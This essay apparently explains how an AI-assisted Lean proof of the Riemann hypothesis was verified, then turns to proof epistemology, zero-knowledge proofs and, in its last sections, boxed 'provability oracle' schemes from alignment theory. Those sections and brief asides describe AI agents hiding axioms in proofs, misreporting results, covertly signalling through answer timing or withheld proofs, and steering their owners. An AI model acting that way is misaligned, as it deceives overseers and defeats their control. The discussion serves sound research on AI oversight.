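For a complex number s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯. Exactly one differentiable function extends this sum to every complex number except 1. The extended function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part ½.

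The zeros matter because they determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The hypothesis implies, for instance, that the number of primes up to x differs from the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate, by less than (√x · log x) / (8π) when x is at least 2,657. For x = 1,000,000, this bound is about 550, and the actual difference is about 130.

Mathlib's definition, named `RiemannHypothesis`, has five parts.

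| Meaning | In Lean |
|---|---|
| For every complex number s, | `∀ (s : ℂ)` |
| if ζ(s) = 0 | `riemannZeta s = 0` |
| and s is not one of the trivial zeros | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` |
| and s is not 1, | `s ≠ 1` |
| then the real part of s is ½. | `s.re = 1 / 2` |

Since n starts at 0, −2 · (n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where ζ is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading of the statement, explains that Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 at 1. The formal version David Loeffler first announced lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the version without the condition would have been false. Because the value isn't 0, Lean can prove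 the two versions equivalent.

A wrong definition of `riemannZeta` would have been more dangerous, because the hypothesis would be trivially true for a function with no zeros. Two theorems in Mathlib rule this out. They show that `riemannZeta` equals the sum above when the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, so a reader can be sure that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function without following how Mathlib constructs it.

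Alpöge and Claude also could not have shaped the statement to fit what they were able to prove, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in a journal sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement.

### The generalized hypothesis covers Dirichlet L-functions

Alpöge's main file proves five theorems. One is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, another restates it, and the other three concern Dirichlet L-functions. These functions add up the same fractions as ζ, but multiply them by repeating weights. For example, the weights 1, 0, −1, 0 give 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps describe how the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Each permitted pattern of weights is called a Dirichlet character. The generalized theorem is that for every Dirichlet character, every zero of the L-function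 with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½.

The word "strictly" is necessary. With weights 1, 0 the function is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 1/2ˢ) · ζ(s). The factor in brackets is zero at every whole multiple of 2πi/log 2 (roughly 9.06i), including 0. These zeros all have real part 0, so the statement would be false if it included the line where the real part is 0.

Alpöge's theorems don't cover the wider families, including Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions, for which mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis". The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself. The three L-function statements come from Alpöge's release and have had less scrutiny than Mathlib's, although they are only about a dozen lines long and use Mathlib's definition of the functions.

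### Compiling 175,187 files

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled the whole archive without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University was the next to do so, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Michael Rubinstein did the same on servers at the University of Waterloo, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

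Compiling the proof was the slow part of checking it. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, it took about 21 hours on a large Amazon cloud machine. Sutherland's build was apparently quicker. Lean can compile many files at once, but it must compile a file's imports before the file itself, and the longest chain of imports here is 203 files long.

If the proof had failed the check, Lean would have shown an error in a particular file. If the machine had run out of memory, as Buzzard's did on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the check would have been inconclusive. Successful compilation doesn't by itself show that a proof is complete, because Lean will compile a theorem with a placeholder where the proof should be and only print a warning. Volunteers therefore also searched the source text, and Maier reports that they found no placeholders, new axioms or shortcuts around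 the kernel.

By 21 November dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, the 61.6 GB file of proof objects that independent checkers read. This agreement helps because Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that had helped write the proof. Anyone worried that the agent might misreport a result can compare their own export with the fingerprint Sutherland published, or rerun Rubinstein's scripts.

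### Matching the theorem to the statement

To check that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar one, volunteers put the five theorem statements in a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator then compared these statements, and the definitions they rely on, with those in the finished proof. Con-leche has a mode that independently implements the same comparison. It accepted the challenge file's 51,692 declarations, such as definitions and theorems, and confirmed all five theorems.

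If Alpöge's code had redefined something, the difference would have appeared here. A prover could also have supplied an altered copy of Mathlib in which `riemannZeta` meant something else. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from the libraries Mathlib uses, with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte.

All five theorems depend only on Mathlib's usual three axioms. If the proof had assumed the hypothesis as an axiom, it would have been listed with those three. Sutherland found 15 axioms declared across the code and its libraries, all in Lean's own core.

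### Running the kernels

The proof could still have relied on a kernel bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof four months earlier. Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the checks in Lean's front end. Maier calls this sound in principle, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Observers therefore checked the proof with several kernels. The table gives Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

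| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187, five of them with a raised step limit |
| Nanoda | full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | full export | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | full export | declined |
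| Official kernel, default and "paranoid" versions | full export | still running |
| Comparator | challenge and full export | statements and axioms matched; kernels still running |

None of the checkers rejected anything, and only a rejection would have been a real failure. The five files that lean4lean had trouble with contain long calculations for the kernel, and lean4lean stops after a set number of steps unless the user raises the limit.

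The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the export because they do not support one data type in the proof. The type is "reflexive", meaning that one can build a value of it from a function that returns values of the same type. An example is a tree with a branch for every natural number, where the function gives the subtree on each branch. These verified checkers had already shown this incompleteness in the Lean Kernel Arena, and it is not evidence against the proof. Con-leche's newest version could handle the type, and by 22 November con-ron had accepted the export too.

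### The runs that had not finished

Lean's official kernel reads an export on a single thread, so it was much slower than Nanoda or con-leche. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the official kernel's runs had still not produced a result the following morning, and neither had the kernel stage of comparator. The communities may have been counting the official kernel's replay of the compiled files, or a run by another volunteer.

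Buzzard said he was waiting for comparator. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". Sutherland's confidence seems justified even on the first day's evidence. Comparator had already matched the statements and the axioms, and had only kernels left to run. The official kernel had accepted every file, and three other checkers had accepted the proof, so a bogus proof would have had to get past all four. A late failure would more probably have come from a time or memory limit.

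Comparator did soon finish checking a proof of Robin's inequality that depends on Alpöge's proof. Under this inequality, the divisors of every n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. It fails at 5,040 itself, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and volunteers derived it by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation of that equivalence. Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full comparator run. A kernel can accept the combined proof only by checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis inside it, so comparator had in effect passed Alpöge's proof as well. Rubinstein's record of the checks, which runs to 26 November, gives no verdict for the comparator run on Alpöge's proof alone.

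### The shorter proof

By then a much shorter proof was available. Volunteers had first tried deleting code that the final theorems did not use. According to Jay, this would have removed at most 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a complete rewrite. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines, and its compact edition has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original.

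Rubinstein ran comparator on the compact edition with six kernels: the official one in its default and paranoid versions, Nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. After five hours, comparator had confirmed all five statements, and every kernel had accepted the proof. His cluster does not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran comparator inside the sandbox on two machines and got the same result.

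The shorter proof uses a newer version of Mathlib than the original. The five statements are worded identically in both proofs, but Sutherland found that some of the definitions they ultimately depend on had changed, and he had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled 32 small theorems about the statements against both versions, and all of them held in both. An important difference is therefore unlikely but still possible. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because the shorter proof is enough without the original.

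Later objections have not disputed the proof's correctness. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not yet recognised the result on 25 November.

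### Six weeks to find, minutes to check

Alpöge's note dates the steps of the discovery from 6 October to 16 November, a period of 41 days.

| Stage | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | not stated | 41 days |
| Compiling the original | large cloud machine | about 21 hours |
| Checking its export with Nanoda | 80 threads | 27 min 42 s |
| Checking its export with con-leche | 64 threads | 3 min 15 s |
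| Compiling the compact edition, with Mathlib already compiled | 12 cores, 24 GB of memory | 1 to 2 hours |

The discovery, counted as 41 days, took about 18,000 times as long as con-leche's check. This ratio is only a rough guide to the work involved, because it compares calendar time for a mathematician and an AI with minutes on one computer, and nobody has said how much computing Claude used. The discovery may also have taken longer than 41 days, since *Quanta*, as Torres summarises it, described months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's guidance.

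The observers spent most of their time compiling, but an observer can skip that step by downloading the 7.7 GB export that Sutherland published. The observer can then check the export with a kernel, without needing Alpöge's source code or having to trust Sutherland. The main obstacle is memory, since con-leche needs about 50 GB for the original proof and comparator about 100 GB, more than most home computers have. The compact edition compiles on an ordinary home computer.

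Con-leche used more than twice as much thread time as its performance on Mathlib would suggest. At the rate it checked Mathlib, 17.4 million lines would take about 12 minutes on eight threads. The actual run used 64 threads and, assuming that all of them were busy throughout, was equivalent to 26 minutes on eight.

Checking a proof is different work without a formal derivation, as a prose proof released the same day shows. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with the help of AI models.

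## What a checked proof tells the observer and what it leaves unknown

When a checker accepts a proof, the observer can conclude that the statement is true, provided that the theory proves only true statements and the checker worked correctly on that file. Under those conditions, a proof from a prover that is trying to deceive the observer, or that found the proof by luck, is as good evidence as one from an honest expert. The prover's motives matter only if the checker has a bug, because a hostile prover will look for one.

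### When no proof arrives

The Riemann hypothesis has had no accepted proof since it was posed in 1859, and it may still be true. A missing proof counts against a statement only to the extent that a proof would have arrived if the statement were true. Suppose the observer gives a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, asks for a proof and receives none. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so how far the observer should lower that estimate depends on how often true statements get acceptable proofs.

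| Chance that a true statement would get a proof | Chance that the statement is true if no proof arrives |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1 percent |
| 80 percent | 17 percent |
| 8 percent | 48 percent |
| 1 percent | just under 50 percent |

The 8 percent could come from a prover that can prove 80 percent of true statements but sends only a tenth of its proofs. When no proof arrives, the observer can't tell whether such a prover failed to find one or is withholding it. Asking for a disproof as well helps, because a derivation of "not P" would show that P is false, but some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof.

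### A program whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle

A statement is *independent* of a theory if the theory can neither prove nor disprove it. Granville (2023) gives an example in *Accepted proofs*, the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1940 that ZFC cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

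Independent statements can also be about ordinary programs. For example, a program could go through every possible derivation in ZFC and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does, because such a proof would also prove ZFC's consistency.

ZFC should not be able to prove that the program stops either, since that would be false. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016) points out that consistency alone does not guarantee this, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. We also have to assume that ZFC proves nothing false about which programs stop.

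Researchers have tried to find the shortest program of this kind. They measure length by the number of states in a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A state is roughly one instruction. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson described a machine with just under 8,000 states. The smallest one listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states, and Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026. The record had been 432 states until 11 October, and ChatGPT helped with two of the four improvements made in those eleven days. A proof in Rocq settles every machine with up to five states, so the smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states.

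A 192-state machine from November looks for a contradiction in New Foundations, a set theory different from ZFC, according to the announcement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). The accompanying Lean proof implies that New Foundations is weak enough for ZFC to prove it consistent. ZFC can therefore settle whether the machine halts, so the machine is not a new record.

In the same way, a stronger theory can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. Lean's logic is one such theory, because it proves that ZF is consistent, and according to BusyBeaverWiki, adding the axiom of choice to ZF does not change which machines the theory can prove run forever. But the wiki also lists a 493-state machine that looks for a contradiction in a theory much stronger than Lean's. If that theory is consistent, Lean cannot prove that the 493-state machine runs forever.

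A prover can't show in ZFC that a statement is independent of ZFC. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that ZFC leaves even one statement unproved would show that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This is why Gödel's and Cohen's results had to assume consistency.

People used to suggest that the Riemann hypothesis might be independent too. Granville called such claims "fatuous" in 2023 and thought it was hubris to treat a problem as an eternal mystery just because nobody understands it yet. A proof of independence would also show that the hypothesis is true, because it would show that no disproof exists, and if the hypothesis were false, a long enough calculation would disprove it.

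Yedidia built a 5,372-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. It was still running after about a day, but Aaronson warned against drawing any conclusion from this, because a similar machine had taken over an hour to compute that 3² is not less than 5. The Lean proof now shows that Yedidia's machine will never stop, which nobody could have learned by running it.

### The prover's other claims

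Suppose a prover sends 500 proofs and the checker accepts them all. The prover may still have been wrong in 99.9 percent of its attempts, because it could have run the checker itself and sent only the proofs that passed. If it then makes a claim without a proof, the 500 accepted proofs give the observer little reason to believe that claim.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko described a similar situation in a 1979 paper on the four-colour theorem. He imagined a Martian mathematician named Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs that his colleagues can check. Later, Simon begins to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they admire him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian mathematics. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer had the same form, except that people have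 evidence that computers are reliable, while the Martians have only Simon's reputation. An observer who asks for a derivation of every claim doesn't have to rely on reputation.

An observer also can't tell from an accepted proof how the prover found it. Alpöge credits Claude with a decisive idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was to use a chain of √X theta lifts, a construction from number theory, for a sum over prime powers up to X. The Lean code would be just as valid if Alpöge had thought of this himself, or if Claude had written the entire proof in response to one prompt. Readers have to rely on Alpöge's account of the discovery. They also can't infer the prover's aims, since a system that wants to help could send the same files as one that wants to gain trust it can later abuse.

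### Misleading with true statements

A prover that chooses what to prove can mislead the observer without proving anything false. For every x from 2 to 10¹⁹, the number of primes up to x is smaller than the logarithmic integral of x, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that this inequality fails for infinitely many larger x. If the prover proves only the first fact and doesn't mention the second, an observer who checks the proof might well guess that the inequality always holds.

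Suppose an observer has to choose between two programs, and the prover proves that program A takes at most n² steps and program B at most n³. This doesn't show that A is faster, because the n³ bound would still be true if B never took more than n steps. A prover trying to get the observer to choose A would have no reason to prove the better bound for B.

The observer can guard against this by choosing which statements the prover has to prove. Here the observer should ask for a proof that A is never slower than B, which the prover cannot supply. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can prove how good their products are. Buyers who know that sellers can do this treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, so all but the worst sellers have a reason to disclose. The argument is weaker for mathematical proofs, because a prover can plausibly claim that it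 looked for a proof and didn't find one.

### Does the observer know that the theorem is true?

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample must contain one of more than a thousand arrangements of countries, and used a computer to show that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. They wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed" by how much it relied on computers.

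Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read through it and check it, and that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not. He concluded that people knew the theorem from experience, as they know the result of an experiment, and not a priori, by reasoning alone. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that proofs by hand can contain long calculations too, and that accepting these also depends on beliefs drawn from experience, such as the belief that whoever did them was careful. Secco and Pereira (2017) relate the dispute to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

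Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can know a theorem a priori even when they rely on a computer's proof. On his account, people may presume that an intelligible message is true unless they have reason to doubt it. Seeing the message on a screen gives them access to it but is not part of their justification, much as memory gives them access to line 3 of a proof while they read line 7.

Tymoczko's description seems to fit an observer of the Riemann hypothesis proof better. Someone who runs con-leche follows none of the steps it accepts and believes the result because of what they know about the program and the machine. Burge's presumption also no longer holds when there are reasons for doubt, and some AI agents have given such reasons by hiding axioms in their proofs. But knowledge that depends on experience need not be less certain. A person who reads a 200-page proof relies on memory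 and attention, which probably fail more often than several independent kernels fail together.

An observer can believe a true result without knowing it. In July 2026, two checkers accepted a bogus Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so anyone who trusted it had apparently good evidence. If the conjecture turns out to be false, those people were right only by luck.

An observer may also depend on other people's knowledge. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. He thought that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows them. *The four color theorem* (Lipton, 2009) gives a good example of such dependence. Lipton tends to believe that Appel and Haken's proof is correct but has no first-hand knowledge of it, and mentions knowing Appel's son, who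 had helped with the programming. With a formal derivation, an observer can run a checker instead of relying on a friend, but still depends on the people who wrote the checker and on those who read the definitions.

### What proofs are for

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the 1979 criticism that Pollack answered, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification would never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics. They thought that few theorems go through the gradual process by which mathematicians come to trust a result. Of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year, they wrote, "only a tiny fraction come to be understood and believed" by many mathematicians (quoted in Koenig 2014, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*). Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later called their observations excellent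 but their conclusions about verification wrong, because they had argued against a version of it that only its most naive supporters defended.

De Millo and his colleagues treated understanding a proof and believing it as things that go together. But many mathematicians believed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two days, even though Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end.

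William Thurston made this distinction in a 1994 essay on proof and progress in mathematics. He thought people argued over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why it was true, and that the argument had little to do with doubts about its truth. Thomas, who had helped find a simpler proof, still called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, 22 years after the first proof. Thurston also described how, early in his career, he proved theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. He later put more effort into explaining his way of thinking so that others could use it.

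In 1999 Yehuda Rav went further and imagined a computer called Pythiagora that instantly and correctly answers any yes-or-no question in mathematics. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because mathematicians would no longer develop the methods and concepts that come from searching for proofs. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, led to sieve methods that number theorists now use on many other problems. A prover that supplies derivations does less harm than Pythiagora, since any new method it used is somewhere in the derivation, though people still have to find it.

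### Scholze's theorem

Checking a proof can also help its author understand it, as it did for Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* recounts how Scholze worked out a proof of a difficult theorem in one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. Afterwards he wasn't sure the proof was right, because it had so many interacting parts that he might have missed something.

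In December 2020 Peter Scholze publicly asked the Lean community to check his proof of a theorem that he wrote might be his most important to date. Johan Commelin led about a dozen mathematicians in formalising the proof, and Scholze answered their questions throughout. On 29 May 2021 Lean accepted the part that had worried him most.

That June, Scholze wrote a post on Buzzard's blog about what he had learned. Commelin had found a much simpler replacement for one of the proof's main tools. Scholze had realised that the central step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

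These insights came from months of work by people who had to spell out every step. If an AI had formalised the proof overnight, Scholze would have had the same assurance that it was correct but might not have gained either insight.

### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

According to Torres, on the day of the release Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and placed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis last because it existed only in Lean. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and intends to understand it and write it up properly.

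The outline is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. A long argument from number theory shows that certain weighted sums over prime powers up to x stay below roughly √x throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, these sums would have to exceed that bound somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
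3. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero to the left of ½ would therefore have a partner to the right, so all of them have real part exactly ½.

The first stage is the hard one. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a draft guide to the proof for the zeta function. The version posted on 21 November had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The guide reduces the main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved.

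So neither account fully explains the number theory in the first stage. Mathematicians can study the rest of the argument while relying on Lean for that part, and they know from the Lean proof that the bound they are trying to explain is true.

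## Learning that a statement is proved without seeing the proof

Mathematicians can study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge published all of it. But a prover can also convince an observer that a statement has a proof while revealing nothing else about the proof. Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover might want to keep others from claiming the theorem, as the title of Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1987) suggests. *zkPi*, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, adds that a proof that a secret program is safe might leak the program's code.

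### Colours in locked boxes

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, use the problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose the graph has 100 lines, and the prover knows a valid colouring and wants to keep it secret. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, for example by swapping red and blue throughout, and locks each point's colour in its own box.
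2. The checker picks one of the 100 lines at random.
3. The prover unlocks the two boxes at the ends of that line.
4. The checker rejects if the two colours are the same. Otherwise the next round starts, with a new shuffle.

A prover with a valid colouring always passes. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line will have a fault however the prover fills the boxes, and the checker has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking a faulty line in each round. The prover therefore passes 1,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Goldreich and his colleagues set the number of rounds at the square of the number of lines, here 10,000, which brings the probability below 1 in 10⁴³.

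The shuffling keeps the colouring secret. If the colours stayed the same, the checker could record what it saw in each round and eventually reconstruct the whole colouring. With a fresh shuffle in each round, the checker sees two different colours, and all six ordered pairs are equally likely whatever the colouring is.

Over a network, encryption replaces the boxes. The prover encrypts each colour together with a random number and opens a box by revealing both. Without the random number, the checker could encrypt red, green and blue itself and see which result matched.

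Blum found a protocol that needs far fewer rounds. The prover's secret is a closed route that visits every point of a graph exactly once. In each round, the prover randomly renames the points and locks up a table showing which points are joined. The checker tosses a coin. On heads, the prover opens everything and shows that the table describes the right graph. On tails, the prover opens only the entries along the route, and the checker sees a closed route through points whose real names it doesn't know. A prover without a route can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so 15 rounds reduce the chance of successful cheating to 1 in 32,768.

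### Faking the record

It isn't obvious how to prove that the checker learns nothing, since it might combine what it sees in unexpected ways. The definition of zero knowledge deals with this by *simulation*. For every efficient strategy the checker could follow, honest or not, there must be an efficient program, the simulator, that produces records of the exchange without the prover's help. These records must be indistinguishable from real ones by any efficient test.

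In the colouring protocol, the simulator guesses which line the checker will pick. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that line and junk in all the others. Then it runs the checker's strategy. If the strategy picks the guessed line, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the round. If not, it discards the round, resets the strategy to its earlier state and tries again. With 100 lines, this takes about 100 attempts per round, so a computer can easily fake a record of 1,000 rounds.

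The checker could therefore work out from a fake exchange, which it can make itself, anything that it can efficiently work out from a real one. It gains only the conviction that the graph has a valid colouring. This guarantee depends on the encryption, because a checker with unlimited computing power could open every box.

The real exchange is still convincing, because a prover facing a live checker can't discard the rounds that go badly. A recording convinces nobody else because anyone could have faked it, so the observer in Blum's title cannot claim the theorem. To convince the public, provers can use Fiat and Shamir's hashing method, which also keeps the evidence hidden.

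### Hiding a Lean proof

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so the protocol works for every problem in NP. One such problem is deciding whether a statement has a derivation of at most L symbols. Blum concluded that a prover can turn any formal proof into a zero-knowledge proof, and gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The observer learns that a derivation within the limit exists and that the prover almost certainly has one. The limit L reveals an upper bound on the derivation's length, but the prover can set L well above the actual length.

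Showing that a theorem is proved without revealing the proof is possible in practice for very small theorems. Laufer and colleagues built a system that does this for part of Lean's logic. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the independent checker Nanoda inside software that proves a program ran correctly. For the theorem n + 0 = 0 + n, generating the zero-knowledge proof took 19 minutes and checking it took 0.27 seconds, while Lean checked the ordinary proof in 0.0023 seconds. At present, the only reason to use such a system is to keep the proof secret. Most of the 19 minutes was spent on a final step whose size doesn't depend on the theorem, so the time need not grow in proportion to the size of the theorem.

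In March 2026, Google had a reason to keep its new quantum circuits secret: they were more efficient designs for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof of its estimates instead. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), bugs in the proof code let outsiders "prove" an even better result that they didn't have, but Google has since fixed the code and its own claims stand.

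*Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others had matched and improved the secret circuits within two months. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that the thing it hides exists, and that alone may prompt people to look for it.

### An AI that can only answer 0 or 1

In alignment theory, the worry is usually that reading the proof could harm the observer, rather than that it would reveal something the prover wants to hide. A very capable and hostile AI might put a manipulative message or a harmful program into a valid proof.

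In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue written mainly by Yudkowsky, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. She moves it to a sealed chamber on the Moon and cuts its answers to a few bits, but Bob still doesn't trust the answers. Finally she suggests that the AI submit proofs, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, of theorems that people chose beforehand. A checker would output 0 or 1, and thermite would then destroy the apparatus. Bob agrees that this might work.

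The reason is that the AI can express very little. If it could write 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, it could choose among 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ messages. Here it sends at most one bit per question, and it doesn't fully control that bit, because a sound checker outputs 0 whenever the statement has no proof, whatever the AI submits. The AI's only choice is whether to submit a proof when it has one.

The timing of the answer must not carry information either. An AI that could answer at any second within ten minutes could convey about nine more bits by choosing among the 600 possible seconds. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, therefore has the checker always report after exactly ten minutes. The checker must also have no exploitable bugs. In July 2026, an oracle that used Lean's official kernel could have output 1 for the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

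An AI can still do harm by withholding proofs over many questions. If it can prove all of 20 statements, it can produce any of 1,048,576 patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold. It might withhold every proof that favours a safe design until its owners give up and ask about a dangerous one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post on using such oracles, calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests running several different AIs, or deciding in advance which questions to ask after each possible answer. The second suggestion limits the AI to plans its owners have already thought of, which may exclude the plans they needed its help to find.

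### Is the oracle any use?

Bob next objects that the system is now useless. Alice says they could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that alignment researchers have hardly ever been stuck for more than perhaps a week on settling a theorem once they knew exactly which one they wanted. The oracle would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades but theirs by a month at most, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them".

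Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob replies that this would again let the AI send detailed information. For example, it could outline a design for another AI, hide a trap in the design, and prove a true statement about some other part of it.

One commenter on the dialogue replied that the oracle is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. Satisfiability and the search for a proof of at most n symbols are both NP-complete, so each can be translated into the other. The length limit is a minor restriction, because a real AI can only submit a proof that fits in its memory. Such an oracle could determine whether a circuit with a given specification exists, or whether a program has a certain kind of bug.

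Another commenter pointed out that the owner, knowing only that a circuit exists, can recover it one bit at a time with yes-or-no questions, just as one can recover a derivation in bounded search.

### Thirteen questions about 8051

Suppose the owner wants a factor of 8051 other than 1 and 8051. Each question is whether the lower half of the remaining range contains one, and the AI gets a 1 by giving the checker such a factor. Starting with the range from 2 to 8050, 13 questions leave a single number.

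The eighth question is whether there is a factor from 65 to 96. An honest AI submits 83, and the later questions narrow the range to 83. A dishonest AI can steer its owner to 97 by submitting nothing. The owner takes the 0 to mean no, searches from 97 to 127 and ends up with 97. This factor is correct, but the AI chose which one the owner would find. The AI has only two factors to choose from here, but a long proof has countless valid variants, and some of them might contain a message.

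Christiano's solution was to put each question to a different AI, rewarding it for a proof and destroying it otherwise. If each AI cares most about its own survival, it will submit a proof whenever it can, and the owner ends up with the first of the shortest proofs that the AIs could find. He also found a way to ask fewer questions. For a proof a trillion symbols long, about 40 questions establish the length. The owner then imposes random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining proofs, and another 40 or so questions determine how many conditions are needed to leave only one. The last AI can then send the whole proof, because the filter will let only that one through.

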